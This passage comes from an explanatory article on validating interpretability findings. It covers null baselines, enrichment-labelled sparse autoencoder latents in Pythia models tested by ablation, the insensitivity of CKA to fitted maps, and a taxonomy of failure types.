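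- The null acceptance rate is the share of nulls that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine cases that pass the descriptive test.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted findings, leaving out nulls, that also pass the consequence test.

A random-network baseline contributes only to the first of these. A low null acceptance rate isn't enough by itself, because a test that rejects everything also has a rate of zero.

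A physics example shows why one test may not be enough. Researchers often try to describe a complicated system with a few variables, and they test whether those variables predict their own future. A description that sets every variable to zero meets this requirement, because the variables stay at zero. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for numerical reasons. On artificial systems with known answers, this test alone accepted 47 of 72 nulls. Adding a second test, which required the variables to preserve chosen measurements, excluded all the nulls and still accepted all 24 genuine descriptions.

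The SAE experiment used two layers each from Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The researchers labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active:

enrichment = P(token comes next | latent active) / P(token comes next)

If "York" is the next token 0.1% of the time overall but 5% of the time when a latent is active, the enrichment is 50. A latent passed if its enrichment was above 4.

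Each of the four layers had four nulls: a random direction, a scrambled latent, a noisy copy of a latent and a rarely active latent. All 16 failed, so the null acceptance rate was zero. But none scored above 1.2, while the learned latents used to make the scrambled and noisy versions scored between 137 and 187. The paper acknowledges that this set of nulls "tests little". An SAE trained on a random transformer would be a harder null. Its single-token latents would include one for "New", which would probably pass because "York" often comes next.

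For the consequence test, the researchers took the 150 most enriched latents from each layer and ablated them one at a time on new text. They computed

S = (ΔL_concept − ΔL_other) / standard error

where ΔL_concept is the increase in prediction error where the labelled token comes next, and ΔL_other is the increase everywhere else. A latent had support if S was above 1.96 and the error on its concept increased. Each latent also had three matched controls, which were latents from the same layer with similar activity but different labels, tested on the same concept.

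Ablation supported the labels of 45% of the 405 latents that could be tested and matched, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points. The control figure is low partly because it combines three controls by majority vote, but it was still only 2% with one control per latent. Enrichment is therefore quite informative about what a latent does, though more than half of the labels lacked support from this test.

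The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance but changed several parts of it after seeing the first results, which is a reason for some caution about the interval. The first version of the analysis gave similar figures, 0.46 for the latents and 0.07 for the controls.

### Why 0.45 could be too low

An ablation test can miss real effects. If the true difference for a latent is two standard errors, for example, random variation will keep S below 1.96 about half the time. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the missing latent. If π is the share of labels that are right, s is the share of right labels that the test detects, and f is the share of wrong labels that it accepts, then

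observed share = sπ + f(1 − π)

To estimate s, the researchers used the gradient of the labelled token's logit to find directions that they expected to affect the concept strongly, then ablated them. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched latents. With f near zero, the true share of correctly labelled latents would be 0.40/0.90, or 44%. But real latents may have subtler effects than directions chosen for their strength. If the test detects only 60% of correctly labelled latents, the true share is 67%.

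In Pythia-410M, the same check failed. In one layer, ablating 93% of the chosen directions harmed predictions of the concept less than it harmed other predictions. The test's sensitivity there is unknown, because measuring it requires directions that have the intended effect.

Activating latents where they were normally inactive gave more support. Of the 405 latents, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The activation test had no matched controls, however, so some of the 65% could come from effects that aren't specific to the concept.

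The figure could also be too high for enriched latents in general. Between 605 and 1,453 latents per layer passed the enrichment test, but the researchers ablated only the top 150. Support was 0.55 among the top 10 in each layer and 0.45 among all 150, so it may be lower still among the rest.

### A similarity score that ignores the mapping

The same paper tests linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. If X and Y hold their activations, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted, then

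CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations match apart from rotation and scale.

The researchers fitted a linear map to convert one Pythia model's activations into another's, then altered the map or the target. To test whether a map preserved the activations' effects, they changed the first model's activations at one position, converted that change with the map, and applied it to the second model. If the map is right, the two models' predictions should shift in similar ways. The table gives medians over four pairs of models and layers.

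| Correspondence | R² | CKA | Correlation of effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Activations paired at random | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Random network as the target | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

CKA easily passes the random-network baseline, scoring 0.61 against 0.03. But the CKA formula doesn't include the fitted map, so rotating the map can't change the score. The descriptive test accepted a correspondence if either R² or CKA was above 0.5, and 12 of 20 null evaluations passed. The intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted the fitted map every time. Results for protein models were similar.

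This is acceptable when CKA is used to test whether two networks arrange their inputs similarly. But CKA is the wrong score for checking a particular map, and more data or random networks would not change that.

### Matching the evidence to the gap

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four types of failure. Estimation error means a result depends on the random seed, the data or the settings, or holds only because a statistical correction is missing. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the kind considered fits badly. Non-identifiability means incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth type is a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim.

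The paper defines the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Misspecification means that the lowest achievable L is still high, as with linear probes for black and white discs, which were wrong at least a fifth of the time. Non-identifiability means that several explanations reach the lowest L, as in the network with two pathways.

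A finding that passes the random-network baseline can still leave any of four questions open. The table lists each question with the evidence that would answer it.

| Open question | Evidence that would answer it | Main type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the network use the structure? | Editing it changes the output as the claim predicts | Mismatch between measure and claim |
| Is the label right? | Cases where rival labels predict different results | Misspecification or non-identifiability |
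| Is the effect specific? | The same edit on matched units, and its effect on unrelated outputs | Mismatch between measure and claim |
| Does it hold on new data? | Fresh inputs, new random seeds and other settings | Estimation error |

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explicit nulls should address much of the mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. Comparison with a random network helps test whether a structure is learned, but not whether the trained network uses it.

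An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, a distinction drawn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches immediately disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region soon recover. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream, so the effect on singing was misleading evidence of what the silenced region does. The paper recommends predicting before an intervention which outputs should change if the part has the proposed role, and which should stay the same. The Othello edits meet the first requirement, because each altered board implies a specific list of legal moves.

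Labels are hardest to check when the alternatives fit the data equally well. Whenever black is about to move in Othello, "mine" and "black" describe the same discs. A linear probe for black discs trained only on these positions could be almost perfect on them, yet get nearly every disc's colour wrong when white is about to move. Testing the probe on a few positions from white's turns would expose the mistake, but comparing it with a random-network baseline would not.

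New data can also show that a label was never testable. In the SAE experiment, 191 of the 600 selected latents had labels that were too rare in the final portion of text to test. Of these, 118 shared the label "send" in "Townsend". It occurred 140 times in the text used for labelling, all in one article, and never in the text used for ablation. These latents might respond to the name or to something else about that article. Counting all 191 as unsupported would lower the consequence agreement rate from 0.45 to 0.31.

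Some claims don't require all of this evidence. Ravichander and colleagues point out that people often reuse a network's sentence vectors for another task. They may only need to know whether tense can be read from the vectors, and a probe can show this even if the original network never used tense.
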